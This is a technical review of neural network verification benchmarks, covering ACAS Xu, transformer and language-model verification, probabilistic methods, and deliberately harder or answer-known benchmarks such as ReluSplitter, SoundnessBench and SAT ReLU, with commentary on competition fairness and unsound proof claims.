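DeepT, a transformer verifier that doesn't split, proved only 2 of the 300. Splitting led to far more proofs, but nearly all of the gain came from splitting ReLU neurons, which these transformers have between their attention layers. Splitting the other functions as well added only seven proofs. On this evidence, techniques from ReLU networks carry over to small transformers better than one would expect from the mathematics of attention.

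However, they don't carry over without additions. Even with ReLU splitting, the verifier has to bound the products and the softmax in every subproblem, and α,β-CROWN already had linear bounds for them. Many transformers also use GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so they have no ReLU neurons to split. On four-layer fully connected GeLU networks, GenBaB raised the number of proofs from 44 to 82 out of 100 with 100 neurons per layer, but only from 27 to 39 with 500.

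Splitting helped least on LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences that also multiplies variable quantities. On two LSTMs trained on CIFAR-10, GenBaB proved 20 and 14 of 100 properties, compared with 16 and 9 without splitting.

### The vision transformer benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of two vision transformers for the competition, based on the work on GenBaB. The networks have 3,072 inputs and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, five to six times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the team's explanation that it made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify. The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which removes one of the difficulties described above.

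| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size (pixels) | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Perturbation used in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.8% | 62.2% |

Each network has 100 instances, each with a time limit of 100 seconds. For each instance, the verifier must determine whether changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, can alter the classification. The team removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and those for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample.

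In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, and ACT claimed to have proved all 200. After the usual rescaling, ACT's claim alone cuts α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

ACT's claim may be correct, since a strong attack found no counterexample to any of these properties and most or all of them may well hold. But the competition was unlikely to catch a false proof, because that requires a counterexample from another tool, and the filter had removed the instances where one was likely to be found. A program that answered "unsat" every time without reading the network could have received the same score. According to the benchmark's description, it may not expose unsound verifiers.

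ACT's weak result on CIFAR-100 and its penalties on ACAS Xu are reasons for caution. In their description of ACT, its developers mention a built-in check that compares the computed bounds with sample runs of the network, which can reveal some errors, but they mention no special technique for attention. Until someone confirms ACT's proofs independently, 123 is the safer figure for what verifiers can do on this benchmark.

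### Object detection

An object detector has to say where things are in an image as well as what they are. The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a much smaller network in place of most of the original. Its input is a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. (The summary table in the competition report lists 1 to 308 inputs, but those figures belong to a benchmark on database networks.)

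The network divides the image into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, which makes 845 boxes. Each box has a position, a confidence score and a classification, and the full output is 21,125 numbers, compared with five for ACAS Xu. The 72 instances have an average time limit of five minutes.

A property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box, not necessarily the same one each time, still identifies the object with enough confidence. Property 3 of ACAS Xu is similar in form: at least one of the other four advisories must score lower than "clear of conflict". A shortcut for the verifier is to find a single box that is right under every change. If no such box exists, it has to show that the boxes never all fail together, which is harder with hundreds of boxes than with four advisories.

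Tumlin and colleagues used three of these 72 properties to demonstrate a probabilistic method. It trains a simpler model to imitate the detector, measures the imitation's error on 9,230 sample images, and enlarges the simpler model's set of possible outputs to allow for that error. The method reported that all three properties hold, in about two minutes each. It guarantees, with 99.9 percent confidence, that at least 99.9 percent of randomly drawn inputs give an output inside the enlarged set. This is much more informative than SobolBox's unproved answers, but an attacker does not draw inputs at random, and up to one input in a thousand could still violate the property. The method is fast because its running time depends on how long the network takes to run, not on how many of its neurons are unstable.

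### Graphs, video and uncertain weights

NNV3 also extends conventional proofs to architectures that ACAS Xu does not represent. Its developers describe the experiments as demonstrations of feasibility, and the models are small. One model classifies four-frame videos of handwritten digits. NNV3 proved it robust on 7 of 10 videos when every pixel in every frame could change by up to 3/255, and could not decide the other three. Other models are graph neural networks that predict voltages in a standard 24-node test grid. The property to verify is that the voltages stay within safe limits when the power at the nodes varies.

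A third experiment varies the weights instead of the inputs, as happens when engineers round weights to save memory. The network classifies digits and has five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons. When the weights in one layer could be off by about as much as 8-bit rounding would cause, NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images keep their classification, while an earlier method proved this for 13. All ten ACAS Xu properties treat the weights as exact, so a perfect score on them doesn't show whether a tool can handle this kind of error.

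### Language models

Useful properties are hard even to state for a language model, because words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts. Verifiers usually let each entry of the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model, change by up to some δ. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), which studies a small text classifier, compares the regions this produces with real edits. A δ of 0.001 only just reaches the closest pairs of synonyms. Replacing a word also changes one embedding a lot, while the region allows only small changes to all of them. The paper therefore warns that its values of δ are not a certificate against actual word changes.

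In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a transformer converts each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small ReLU network that classifies the embedding, not the transformer. Each property covers a box around the embeddings of automatically generated paraphrases. If the transformer maps another paraphrase to a point outside the box, the proof does not cover it.

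Other researchers have verified parts of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the larger network in the vision transformer benchmark. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about individual attention heads in the first two layers. It examines 480 cases per layer, covering five samples, 12 heads and eight positions in the text. A full symbolic description of one attention score would need about 590,000 terms, so the method computes bounds on the score directly from its formula, which takes about a second per sample.

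In the same experiments, CROWN computed better bounds than plain intervals on the small models but worse ones on GPT-2. The method that works best on small networks may therefore not be the best for a large one, even when all of them are transformers.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify a different property, which is how far a language model layer's outputs can differ from those of a simpler network trained to stand in for it. Researchers often interpret such stand-ins to understand the model. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on the difference over a region of possible inputs to the layer. Some of these proofs cover GPT-2's fully connected blocks, but none covers its attention layers. Special training of one stand-in reduced the proved limit by about 90 percent.

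Their verifier does not yet scale to the whole model, so they build the region for each layer from the values that paraphrased sentences produce there. This region is not guaranteed to contain every value that can occur. To join the layers into a single proof, they would have to show that every output of one block lies inside the region they verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region is still about five times too small.

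Some of the properties one would like to prove about modern networks are false, so better verifiers won't be able to prove them. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases. They suggest retraining parts of a model to make it more robust, and recommend designing future language models with verification in mind.

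## What is the case for keeping ACAS Xu?

ACAS Xu is worth keeping because its answers are known and because researchers can pose harder questions about the same networks. Two other arguments are weaker. Its properties describe sensible behaviour for an aircraft, but most of the violations in the benchmark are harmless. Like ACAS Xu, many controllers have few inputs, but some of them are much harder to verify.

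### Properties that mean something

Most benchmarks in the 2020 VNN-COMP competition were image classifiers, according to its code repository, *vnn comp*. ACAS Xu was the exception, because it came with defined relationships between inputs and outputs. While a robustness proof for one photograph covers only that photograph and its near-copies, a proof of ACAS Xu's property 3 covers every head-on encounter within a range of distances and speeds, including encounters nobody has recorded.

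Properties like these can also be harder to prove than local robustness. In *Learning to Split*, a study of splitting rules, Swisa and Katz (2025) ran the verifier Marabou on both kinds of question about ACAS Xu networks. With one standard splitting rule and a one-hour limit, Marabou timed out on 16 percent of their instances of properties 1 to 4, but on only 5 percent of the local robustness questions. The comparison is rough, since all the robustness questions concerned a single network.

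However, most of the violations in the benchmark would not worry an engineer. Of the 47 violations, 39 are of property 2, and Katz and colleagues judged the counterexamples they found to that property acceptable. Another six are of properties 3 and 4. Each property holds on 42 networks, the same number that Katz and colleagues originally checked, so the six violations are probably on networks they left out. The other two are one violation each of properties 7 and 8. Finding all 47 shows that a tool searches well, but it reveals little about the aircraft's safety.

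ACAS Xu is also no longer the only benchmark of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe others, including one that checks whether a power-grid model's predictions stay within transmission-line limits.

### Controllers with few inputs

A controller often takes only a few measurements as input, such as a position, a speed and an angle. In the competition, the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which concerns a small drone, and the cersyve control networks have at most six inputs. ACAS Xu resembles these more than any image classifier does.

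But a good score on ACAS Xu doesn't guarantee a good score on other controllers. Only two tools did well on LSNC-ReLU, whose properties concern stability. These properties use a function V that should fall as the drone settles, and they cover the states x for which

c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

This region is a ring, not a box, and the verifier has to account for how the drone moves as well as what the controller does. That may be why so few tools succeeded.

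Some controllers have few inputs only because researchers changed them to make verification easier. The aircraft-taxiing controller in linearizenn takes camera images as input. Its developers added an image generator that turns four numbers into a picture for the controller. Two describe the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two its surroundings. The combined network has four inputs, but the controller on a real aircraft would still receive camera images, and a proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce.

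ACAS Xu is a reasonable example of a controller that takes processed measurements as input and chooses among a few actions, but it is a poor guide to stability proofs or to controllers that use cameras.

### Known answers

Anyone can check the 47 violated properties by running the network on the counterexamples. The 139 proved properties are harder to check, because the competition doesn't require tools to supply evidence for a proof. Confidence in them comes from agreement between tools with different methods, such as α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, which are unlikely to share a bug.

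Known answers also help readers interpret other people's results. In the experiments by Swisa and Katz, Marabou with its best splitting rule found 42 violations of properties 1 to 4, proved 105 instances and timed out on 23. The whole benchmark has only 45 violated instances of these properties, so the property must hold in at least 20 of the 23 timeouts. Nobody could work this out for CIFAR-100, where many answers are still unknown.

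A fixed set also makes it easier to compare results across years, since the number of instances and the time limit have not changed since 2023. The rules for counterexamples have changed, though. Ladner and colleagues explain that under the old tolerance, one tool could in principle get credit for a proof and another for a counterexample on the same instance. Since 2026, a counterexample whose output narrowly fails to violate the property can't count against another tool's proof.

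Because the answers are public, developers can tune a tool to them. A program could even store the 139 "unsat" answers and return them without analysing anything. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but the possibility is a reason to treat the benchmark as a test for bugs rather than as a contest.

Software companies use ACAS Xu in teaching. In its 2026 software release, MathWorks introduced a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, that covers all of the competition's ACAS Xu properties.

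### How often does a network violate a property?

A single counterexample is enough to show that a network violates property 2, but working out how often it does so is much harder. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the output is safe. This probability is not the same as the share of the input region that is safe, because inputs near the centre of the distribution count for more.

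Their method starts with one box that contains almost all of the probability, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on sample points in the box. If some are safe and others unsafe, favour samples whose outputs are close to the boundary between the two.
3. Use the samples to build a regression tree, a series of cuts that tries to separate safe points from unsafe ones. The tree divides the box into smaller boxes.
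4. Compute CROWN bounds on each smaller box and label it entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided.

The method stops when every undecided box has a negligible probability. The probability of safety must then lie between

L = total probability of the safe boxes

and

U = 1 − total probability of the unsafe boxes.

The samples affect only where the method cuts. The guarantee comes from the CROWN bounds, so a misleading sample can waste time but can't produce a false result.

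Li and colleagues tested property 2 on nine of the 45 networks. They compared their method with ProbStar, which follows the linear pieces of a ReLU network, and with a basic branch-and-bound method that always halves the longest side of a box. The basic method timed out after two hours on all nine. The table shows the other two methods' results on four of those networks.

| Network | Probability of safety, new method | Probability of safety, ProbStar | Seconds, new method | Seconds, ProbStar |
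|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 98.5 to 100.0% | 93.4 to 99.7% | 47 | 316 |
| 3-1 | 92.3 to 97.2% | 91.4 to 97.0% | 190 | 274 |
| 4-7 | 91.3 to 97.9% | 87.9 to 97.9% | 382 | 436 |
| 5-3 | 97.3 to 100.0% | 95.4 to 100.0% | 81 | 145 |

The new method gave the narrower range on all nine networks, but ProbStar gave the lower upper limit on eight. The new method was therefore better at proving that inputs are safe, and ProbStar was better at proving that they are unsafe. Together, the two results for network 3-1 imply that between 3.0 and 7.7 percent of inputs violate the property.

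This supports the argument that the networks can still be difficult. Finding a violation is usually quick, but measuring how often violations occur took minutes and left several percent of the probability undecided. The timeouts are weaker evidence, because the basic method is far simpler than the branch and bound in a modern verifier. Within half an hour, the basic method finished two of nine related networks that use the smooth activation function tanh. Li and colleagues also chose the settings for their own method by trying 250 combinations on network 1-6, one of the nine test networks.

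Their description of property 2 also has a problem. They call an output unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, meaning the network recommends it, but the standard property forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score. For a distant, slow intruder, "clear of conflict" is usually the right advice, so their definition would make most outputs unsafe. Since they report that over 90 percent are safe, they probably tested the standard property and described it wrongly.

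They also tested a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 hidden neurons. The undecided probability ranged from 8 to 65 percent, compared with 1.5 to 7.6 percent on ACAS Xu, though some of the difference comes from the coarser stopping rule they used for the rocket. They didn't run the basic method on the rocket controller because they expected too many boxes. Four more inputs can therefore make verification much harder, even for a small controller.

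### Comparing two networks

The 2026 competition added two benchmarks based on ACAS Xu, called "monotonic" and "isomorphic". Each has 50 instances, with about 100 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues do not describe their properties, but the names correspond to features of VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the language the competition uses to state properties.

The old version of VNN-LIB could describe only one network at a time. To compare two networks, researchers had to merge them into a single file, so they verified a file that nobody would deploy. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lets one property refer to several networks and state how they are related. Two networks may be equal, which is useful for proving monotonicity, or isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure but different weights. An engineer might compare isomorphic networks to check that retraining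 or rounding the weights has not changed the behaviour much.

If the benchmarks follow these examples, a monotonic instance compares two inputs to one network. Suppose x and x′ describe the same encounter, except that the intruder is farther away in x′. A sensible requirement would be

f(x′) ≤ f(x),

where f is the score for "clear of conflict" and a lower score is better. An isomorphic instance would compare two networks f and g on the same input, and might require that

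|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

for every x in the region. These formulas are only illustrations, as the actual properties may differ.

Comparing networks is difficult because errors in the bounds add up. Suppose two identical networks each compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0. If a verifier bounds each network separately, it gets [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. CROWN bounds keep track of the shared input, but the best they can prove without splitting is that the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A specialised verifier can instead use the fact that

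ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) always lies between 0 and a − b.

Here a = b, so the difference is exactly 0. This rule also works well when the weights differ slightly, because a − b is then small. *Revisiting Differential Verification*, a paper on zonotope methods for comparing networks, reports that specialised tools still outperform general verifiers that analyse a merged network.

In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 isomorphic instances and PyRAT solved 40. Both tools had solved every instance of the original benchmark, so the isomorphic version distinguishes two tools that the original does not. Four tools solved all 50 monotonic instances, so that version was saturated in its first year.

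Some low scores on these benchmarks may be due to the new language, VNN-LIB 2.0. Developers whose tools couldn't read part of a VNN-LIB 2.0 file normally used the old version instead, but these two benchmarks have no old version. PyRAT solved 40 of the isomorphic properties, so it could evidently read them, and it more likely missed the other ten because they were difficult.

Researchers can also use ACAS Xu to study how the networks steer an aircraft over a whole flight. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposes a benchmark for this, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. This is closer to what matters in flight, because a network could satisfy property 3 at every moment and still turn the aircraft the wrong way.

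### Learning which neuron to split

Researchers still use ACAS Xu to test new methods. Swisa and Katz used it to test a splitting rule that Marabou learns from experience. They reason that engineers often check many related properties of the same network, so a verifier should be able to learn from earlier runs which neurons are worth splitting.

At each step, a program chooses a neuron and whether to try its active or inactive case first. It bases the choice on the bounds of each neuron, the scores that existing rules would assign, and how far the search has progressed. Once the search below a split is complete, the program receives a penalty:

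penalty = (number of splits used) / (2^k − 1),

where k is the number of neurons that were still undecided. The program first imitates existing rules and then improves through trial and error. Training took about two hours for each of two sets of problems.

The penalty gives little guidance early in a search. With 50 undecided neurons, even a million splits produce a penalty of about one billionth. The program probably learns its early choices mainly by imitation.

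The table compares the learned rule with three fixed rules. Marabou ran on one processor with a one-hour limit per question, and the average times count each timeout as an hour.

| Splitting rule | Properties 1 to 4: solved of 170 | Average seconds | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
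| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

ACAS Xu suits this claim fairly well, because its 45 networks have the same structure and share four properties. But the learned rule solved only two more standard instances than BaBSR, and another training run could change a margin that small. The robustness test may also have included some training questions. Swisa and Katz say they trained on about 5 percent of the 3,000 questions and tested on the rest, which should leave about 2,850, but they report results for 2,970.

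The experiment shows that learning can help Marabou on small, closely related networks, but not that the rule would help the strongest verifiers, which solve the standard instances in seconds, or work on networks with thousands of neurons. Swisa and Katz call for tests on a wider range of benchmarks and architectures.

### Cutting the input region at an angle

Ordinary input splitting cuts a box parallel to its sides. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, let a verifier cut at any angle. They illustrate the advantage with a network that computes the larger of two inputs:

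max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x),

where x and y lie between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.

The neuron changes state along the diagonal y = x. However often a verifier cuts parallel to the sides, the box at the corner (1, 1) still contains points on both sides of the diagonal, so the neuron is unstable there. After the verifier halves the range of x ten times towards that corner, the upper limit is 1026/1025, just above 1. If it instead cuts once along the diagonal, the neuron is stable on both sides and the verifier proves the property.

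The tool DCut in effect splits neurons by cutting the input region. It takes the angle of each cut from the linear formulas that bound an unstable neuron. It then rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and uses linear programming to find the new ranges of the inputs. It also keeps bounds from earlier steps.

Hjort and Rezine found that DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5 percent of ACAS Xu instances. On one instance of property 3, DCut needed 64 subproblems, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster in only 11.6 percent of instances, because solving linear programs takes time.

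ACAS Xu is a sensible benchmark for testing the claim that angled cuts reduce the number of subproblems, because ordinary input splitting already works well on it and is therefore a strong alternative to compare against. The baseline is a bigger weakness, since ReluVal dates from 2018 and DCut also uses Neurify's tighter bounds. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the angled cuts, how much from the tighter bounds, and how much from remembering earlier results. Running DCut with only ordinary cuts on the same benchmark would have answered this.

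ACAS Xu is less suitable for judging whether DCut is useful in practice. DCut's linear programs have only five variables on ACAS Xu, but on a CIFAR-100 image they would have 3,072, and the rotation matrix would have more than nine million entries. Hjort and Rezine suggest adding their cuts to a stronger verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which would at least show whether the cuts still help when the bounds are already tight.

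## Can harder and fairer benchmarks be built deliberately?

Researchers can make an easy benchmark harder or build new ones whose answers they know in advance, but nobody has yet shown that results on these artificial problems predict how well a verifier works on the networks engineers want to use. Fairness is also difficult, because many of the people who design and choose the benchmarks compete on them.

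Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), complain that many existing benchmarks have become trivial, while the harder ones often remain unsolvable. They add that many of the competition's benchmarks lack variety because they come from verifier developers, and they cite ACAS Xu as an example. In the 2026 competition, Nguyen and Li repeated the complaint and specifically mentioned a lack of different architectures.

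### An equivalent but harder network

Li and Nguyen's program, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to analyse. By default it looks for neurons that are always active, which cause a verifier no trouble, and replaces them with unstable ones. The method rests on an identity that holds for all numbers z and t:

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z).

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable, so it adds no slack. With t = 2, the two new neurons each receive an input between −1 and 1, so both are unstable.

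A verifier that encloses each new neuron between straight lines can no longer recover z exactly. At z = 2 both neurons output 0, but the upper line for the first neuron allows 0.5. The verifier therefore gets an upper limit of 2.5 on a quantity that equals 2, and by symmetry a lower limit of 1.5. If z runs from l to u, the error at z = t is

(t − l)(u − t) / (u − l),

which is largest when t is in the middle of the range, where it equals a quarter of the range's width.

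The verifier can still prove that z never exceeds 3. The error causes problems when the network combines z with something related to it. For example, if z equals an input x and the output is z − x, the original network always outputs 0, but the verifier can only prove that the rewritten network's output lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

The paper's construction is slightly more general than the identity above, which uses the factors 1 and −1. It multiplies the input of one new neuron by a positive factor and the input of the other by a negative factor, and the next layer divides both factors out. The next layer also applies a ReLU to the result, so the group reproduces the original neuron even where z is negative. In the paper's example, z lies between 3 and 7 and t is 4.5. For a convolutional layer, ReluSplitter replaces a whole filter and chooses the t that destabilises the most positions in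 the image.

Li and Nguyen say that the rewriting in their example raises the number of possible branches from 2² to 2⁴, but this overstates the extra work. They note in their proof that the two new neurons are never active together and are both inactive only when z is exactly t. Apart from that value, at most 2³ combinations can occur, and a verifier that tracks the link between the two neurons can determine the state of both with one split.

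### What it did to ACAS Xu

Li and Nguyen tested the method on 156 ACAS Xu instances that verifiers could solve within 60 seconds, so their results exclude the hardest instances. They rewrote always-active neurons in the first layer. They also built a control version of each network with the same number of extra neurons but no extra instability. The table shows the change in running time from the original networks, on ACAS Xu and on a benchmark of handwritten digits.

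| Verifier | ACAS Xu, control (average) | ACAS Xu, rewritten (average) | ACAS Xu, rewritten (median) | Digits, rewritten (average) | Digits, rewritten (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | −7% | −2% | 0% | +1,161% | +10% |
| NeuralSAT | +13% | +85% | +19% | +539% | +29% |
| nnenum | +10% | +41% | +15% | +649% | +373% |
| Marabou | +25% | +184% | +42% | +559% | +72% |

The rewriting barely slowed α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu, and even the worst instance took only 46 percent longer. Li and Nguyen explain that fixed overhead, such as loading software libraries, accounts for most of the running time on easy instances. The low input dimension probably matters too. A verifier that splits the input region soon reaches boxes where z is entirely above or below t, which makes both new neurons stable again. On properties with wide input regions, such as property 1, few first-layer neurons are likely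 to be always active, so ReluSplitter has few neurons to split.

Verification slowed down much more on the digit networks, but the medians show that a minority of instances account for most of the increase. On two benchmarks of colour photographs, 55 rewritten instances timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen ran them again with a limit of 20 minutes, and only seven were solved. The method can therefore turn an instance that is too easy into one that is too hard, and they criticise existing benchmarks for containing both kinds. Rewriting fewer neurons might produce more instances of intermediate difficulty.

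The control networks also show that some of the difficulty is unrelated to instability. On one of the photograph benchmarks, α,β-CROWN took on average about four times as long with the control networks as with the originals, and about seven times as long with the destabilised ones. It timed out on some control instances even though it solved the original and destabilised versions quickly. nnenum crashed on some destabilised networks that the other tools handled without error. Such results help developers find weaknesses in their programs, but they make it harder to treat a slowdown as a measure of the problem's difficulty.

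The 2026 competition included a ReluSplitter benchmark of 120 instances, based on ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and two sets of image networks. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools solved all 120, while PyRAT solved 94 (78.3 percent). The benchmark therefore separates PyRAT from the other leading tools, which the original ACAS Xu does not, but it is already saturated at the top. PyRAT's misses may not come from the rewriting, because the benchmark also contains image networks and some of its instances use unmodified networks.

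ReluSplitter also adds little variety to benchmarks. It turns fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks into other networks of the same types, so a tool that can't analyse attention is at no disadvantage on them.

### Varying the network systematically

*Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) introduced GDVB, which generates varied benchmarks from an existing verification problem. It systematically changes features of the network and the property, such as the number of layers or the size of the input region.

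Building benchmarks deliberately would help explain why verifiers perform differently on ACAS Xu and image benchmarks. The two differ in size, architecture, type of property and number of inputs, so we can't tell from the scores which difference makes a verifier do worse. In a planned set of networks, each feature varies independently of the others. Four features with three levels each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen networks are enough to pair every level of each feature with every level of each of the others.

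But GDVB has to train new networks. According to Li and Nguyen, it relies on training data and on distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one. This takes a lot of computation, and because the imitation is imperfect, the new verification problem may have a different answer from the original. ReluSplitter avoids both drawbacks by keeping the network's function the same.

Researchers could train imitations of the ACAS Xu networks without the original training data, which is not public. Because the original networks have only five inputs, researchers could run them on as many points as they like and train the imitations on the results. They could then compare shallow and deep networks, or narrow and wide ones, that all produce nearly the same advice for the aircraft.

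### Choosing instances by how hard they were

Konstantin Kaulen, who also entered the minimal verifier SuperSimple, took a different approach for the 2026 competition. His benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, uses six image classifiers whose training was designed to make robustness provable. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and sorted the properties by how long they took. He then drew ten for each network:

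| Time α,β-CROWN needed | Drawn per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Not solved in 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |

This avoids the usual problem of nearly every instance being either too easy or too hard. In 2026 the best tool solved 38 of the 60 instances (63.3 percent), which leaves room for progress.

However, the sampling largely determined that score. α,β-CROWN had already solved 42 of the 60 instances during the selection, and the competition allowed an average of only six minutes per instance. Even if verifiers had made no progress, the best score would probably have been somewhat below 42. The score is also a poor measure of how often verification fails on these networks, because the properties that α,β-CROWN could not solve make up 30 percent of the benchmark but only 5 percent of the 60,000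 that Kaulen sampled from.

### Problems with known answers

A harder benchmark makes false proofs harder to detect, because often no other tool can check them. *SAT ReLU*, by Edoardo Manino, avoids this by starting from logic puzzles whose answers are known. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and it has a solution if some assignment satisfies them all. The benchmark turns 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without into networks with one hidden layer each.

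A small example shows how such an encoding can work. Let a and b be numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. For the condition "a or b", one neuron computes

ReLU(1 − a − b),

which is 1 if both are false and 0 if at least one is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds.

Fractions could cheat. The four conditions "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" contradict one another, yet all four neurons are 0 at a = b = 0.5. The network therefore needs a second output that is 0 only when every variable is exactly 0 or 1. One can build it by adding up

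ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all variables x. A counterexample in *SAT ReLU* must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, and such a point exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a classifier to have a known counterexample. For a chosen image, it picks a random point x* within the allowed changes and assigns it a wrong class w. Training then has two conflicting goals: the network must classify x* as w, but it must classify correctly every other altered image that an adversarial attack finds. Without the second goal, a verifier would find a counterexample by a quick attack and never attempt a proof.

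For the first goal, training minimises the average over all planted points of

max(0, f_y(x*) − f_w(x*) + λ),

where f_y and f_w are the scores for the right and the wrong class. The penalty disappears once the wrong class leads by λ. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the point more obvious to attacks, so they don't reward one. For the second goal, they train on altered images from several recent rounds, because training only on the newest ones often undid what the network had learned from earlier ones. Finally, they run a stronger attack and discard every planted instance on which it succeeds. They also mix in ordinary instances, so that a developer can't assume that every property is false.

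The full set has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Zhou and colleagues had good reason to look for such bugs. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every property in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later established that the result was unsound because of a problem with an external solver it used. ACT's unconfirmed 2026 result is the same kind of claim about the same benchmark.

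The competition doesn't yet make full use of known answers, because its rules penalise a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. If no tool finds a planted counterexample, a false proof on that instance goes unpenalised. Ladner and colleagues list scoring against the known answers as an idea for future competitions.

Hidden counterexamples also test only one kind of mistake. A cautious verifier that never claims a proof would pass, so one also needs difficult properties that are certain to hold. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build these from formulas whose robustness they can prove by hand. One of their designs uses pairs of neurons such as

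ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1),

which can never be negative, because the first input is always larger. If s lies between −1 and 1, a verifier that encloses each neuron separately between straight lines can't prove a lower limit better than −0.405. If the network adds a constant of less than 0.405 to an average of many such pairs, the correct class always wins, but the verifier can't prove it without splitting.

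Troxell and colleagues used their generator to test five verifiers and found a bug and several problems with numerical tolerances. They object that ReluSplitter varies only one source of difficulty and takes its answers from the original benchmark. The second objection matters little for ACAS Xu, whose answers are known, but it matters for image benchmarks such as CIFAR-100.

### Who chooses the benchmarks?

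Most of these benchmarks come from people with a tool in the competition. Nguyen co-develops NeuralSAT, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed the competition's version of *SoundnessBench*. Based on Ladner and colleagues' list of proposers, people who entered a tool in 2026 supplied at least 13 of the 24 main-track benchmarks, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team.

The participants also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of them vote for it, and otherwise it goes to a separate track with its own ranking. A team whose tool can't analyse some architecture has little reason to vote for a benchmark that uses it. The arrangement is practical because tool developers know what is difficult and are willing to do the work, but it lets them influence the benchmarks they compete on.

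The 2026 results don't suggest that α,β-CROWN wins because of the benchmarks its team proposed. It scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track, and 38.5 of the 56 points it missed were on the vision transformers, which its team proposed. On the 17 benchmarks its team did not propose, it must have averaged at least about 99 points out of 100. Its only incorrect answer in the main track was also on one of the team's benchmarks, *SoundnessBench*. The team's benchmarks probably affect the lower places in the ranking more. The seven benchmarks are worth up to 700 points, and tools such as CORA that did not enter several of them, or solved nothing on them, fell far behind.

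Measuring difficulty with a single verifier creates another bias. Suppose two tools each solve 90 percent of a large set of problems, and their failures are unrelated. If a researcher builds a benchmark from the problems the first tool failed to solve, that tool will score 0 and the second 90 percent, although they are equally good. Challenging Certified Training has a milder bias of this kind against α,β-CROWN, because it includes far more of that tool's failures than a random sample would. Filtering CIFAR-100 with plain CROWN bounds put SuperSimple at a similar disadvantage.

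One remedy is to measure difficulty with several verifiers that work in different ways, and another is to use measures that don't depend on any one tool's running time. Troxell and colleagues propose one such measure, a "Difficulty Profile", which is a set of estimates that distinguish sources of difficulty, such as loose bounds and complicated behaviour of the network near the input.

### Does artificial difficulty represent practice?

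Whether a problem is realistic hardly matters for finding bugs. A verifier that returns a false proof on a logic puzzle has a fault that could also affect a proof about an aircraft.

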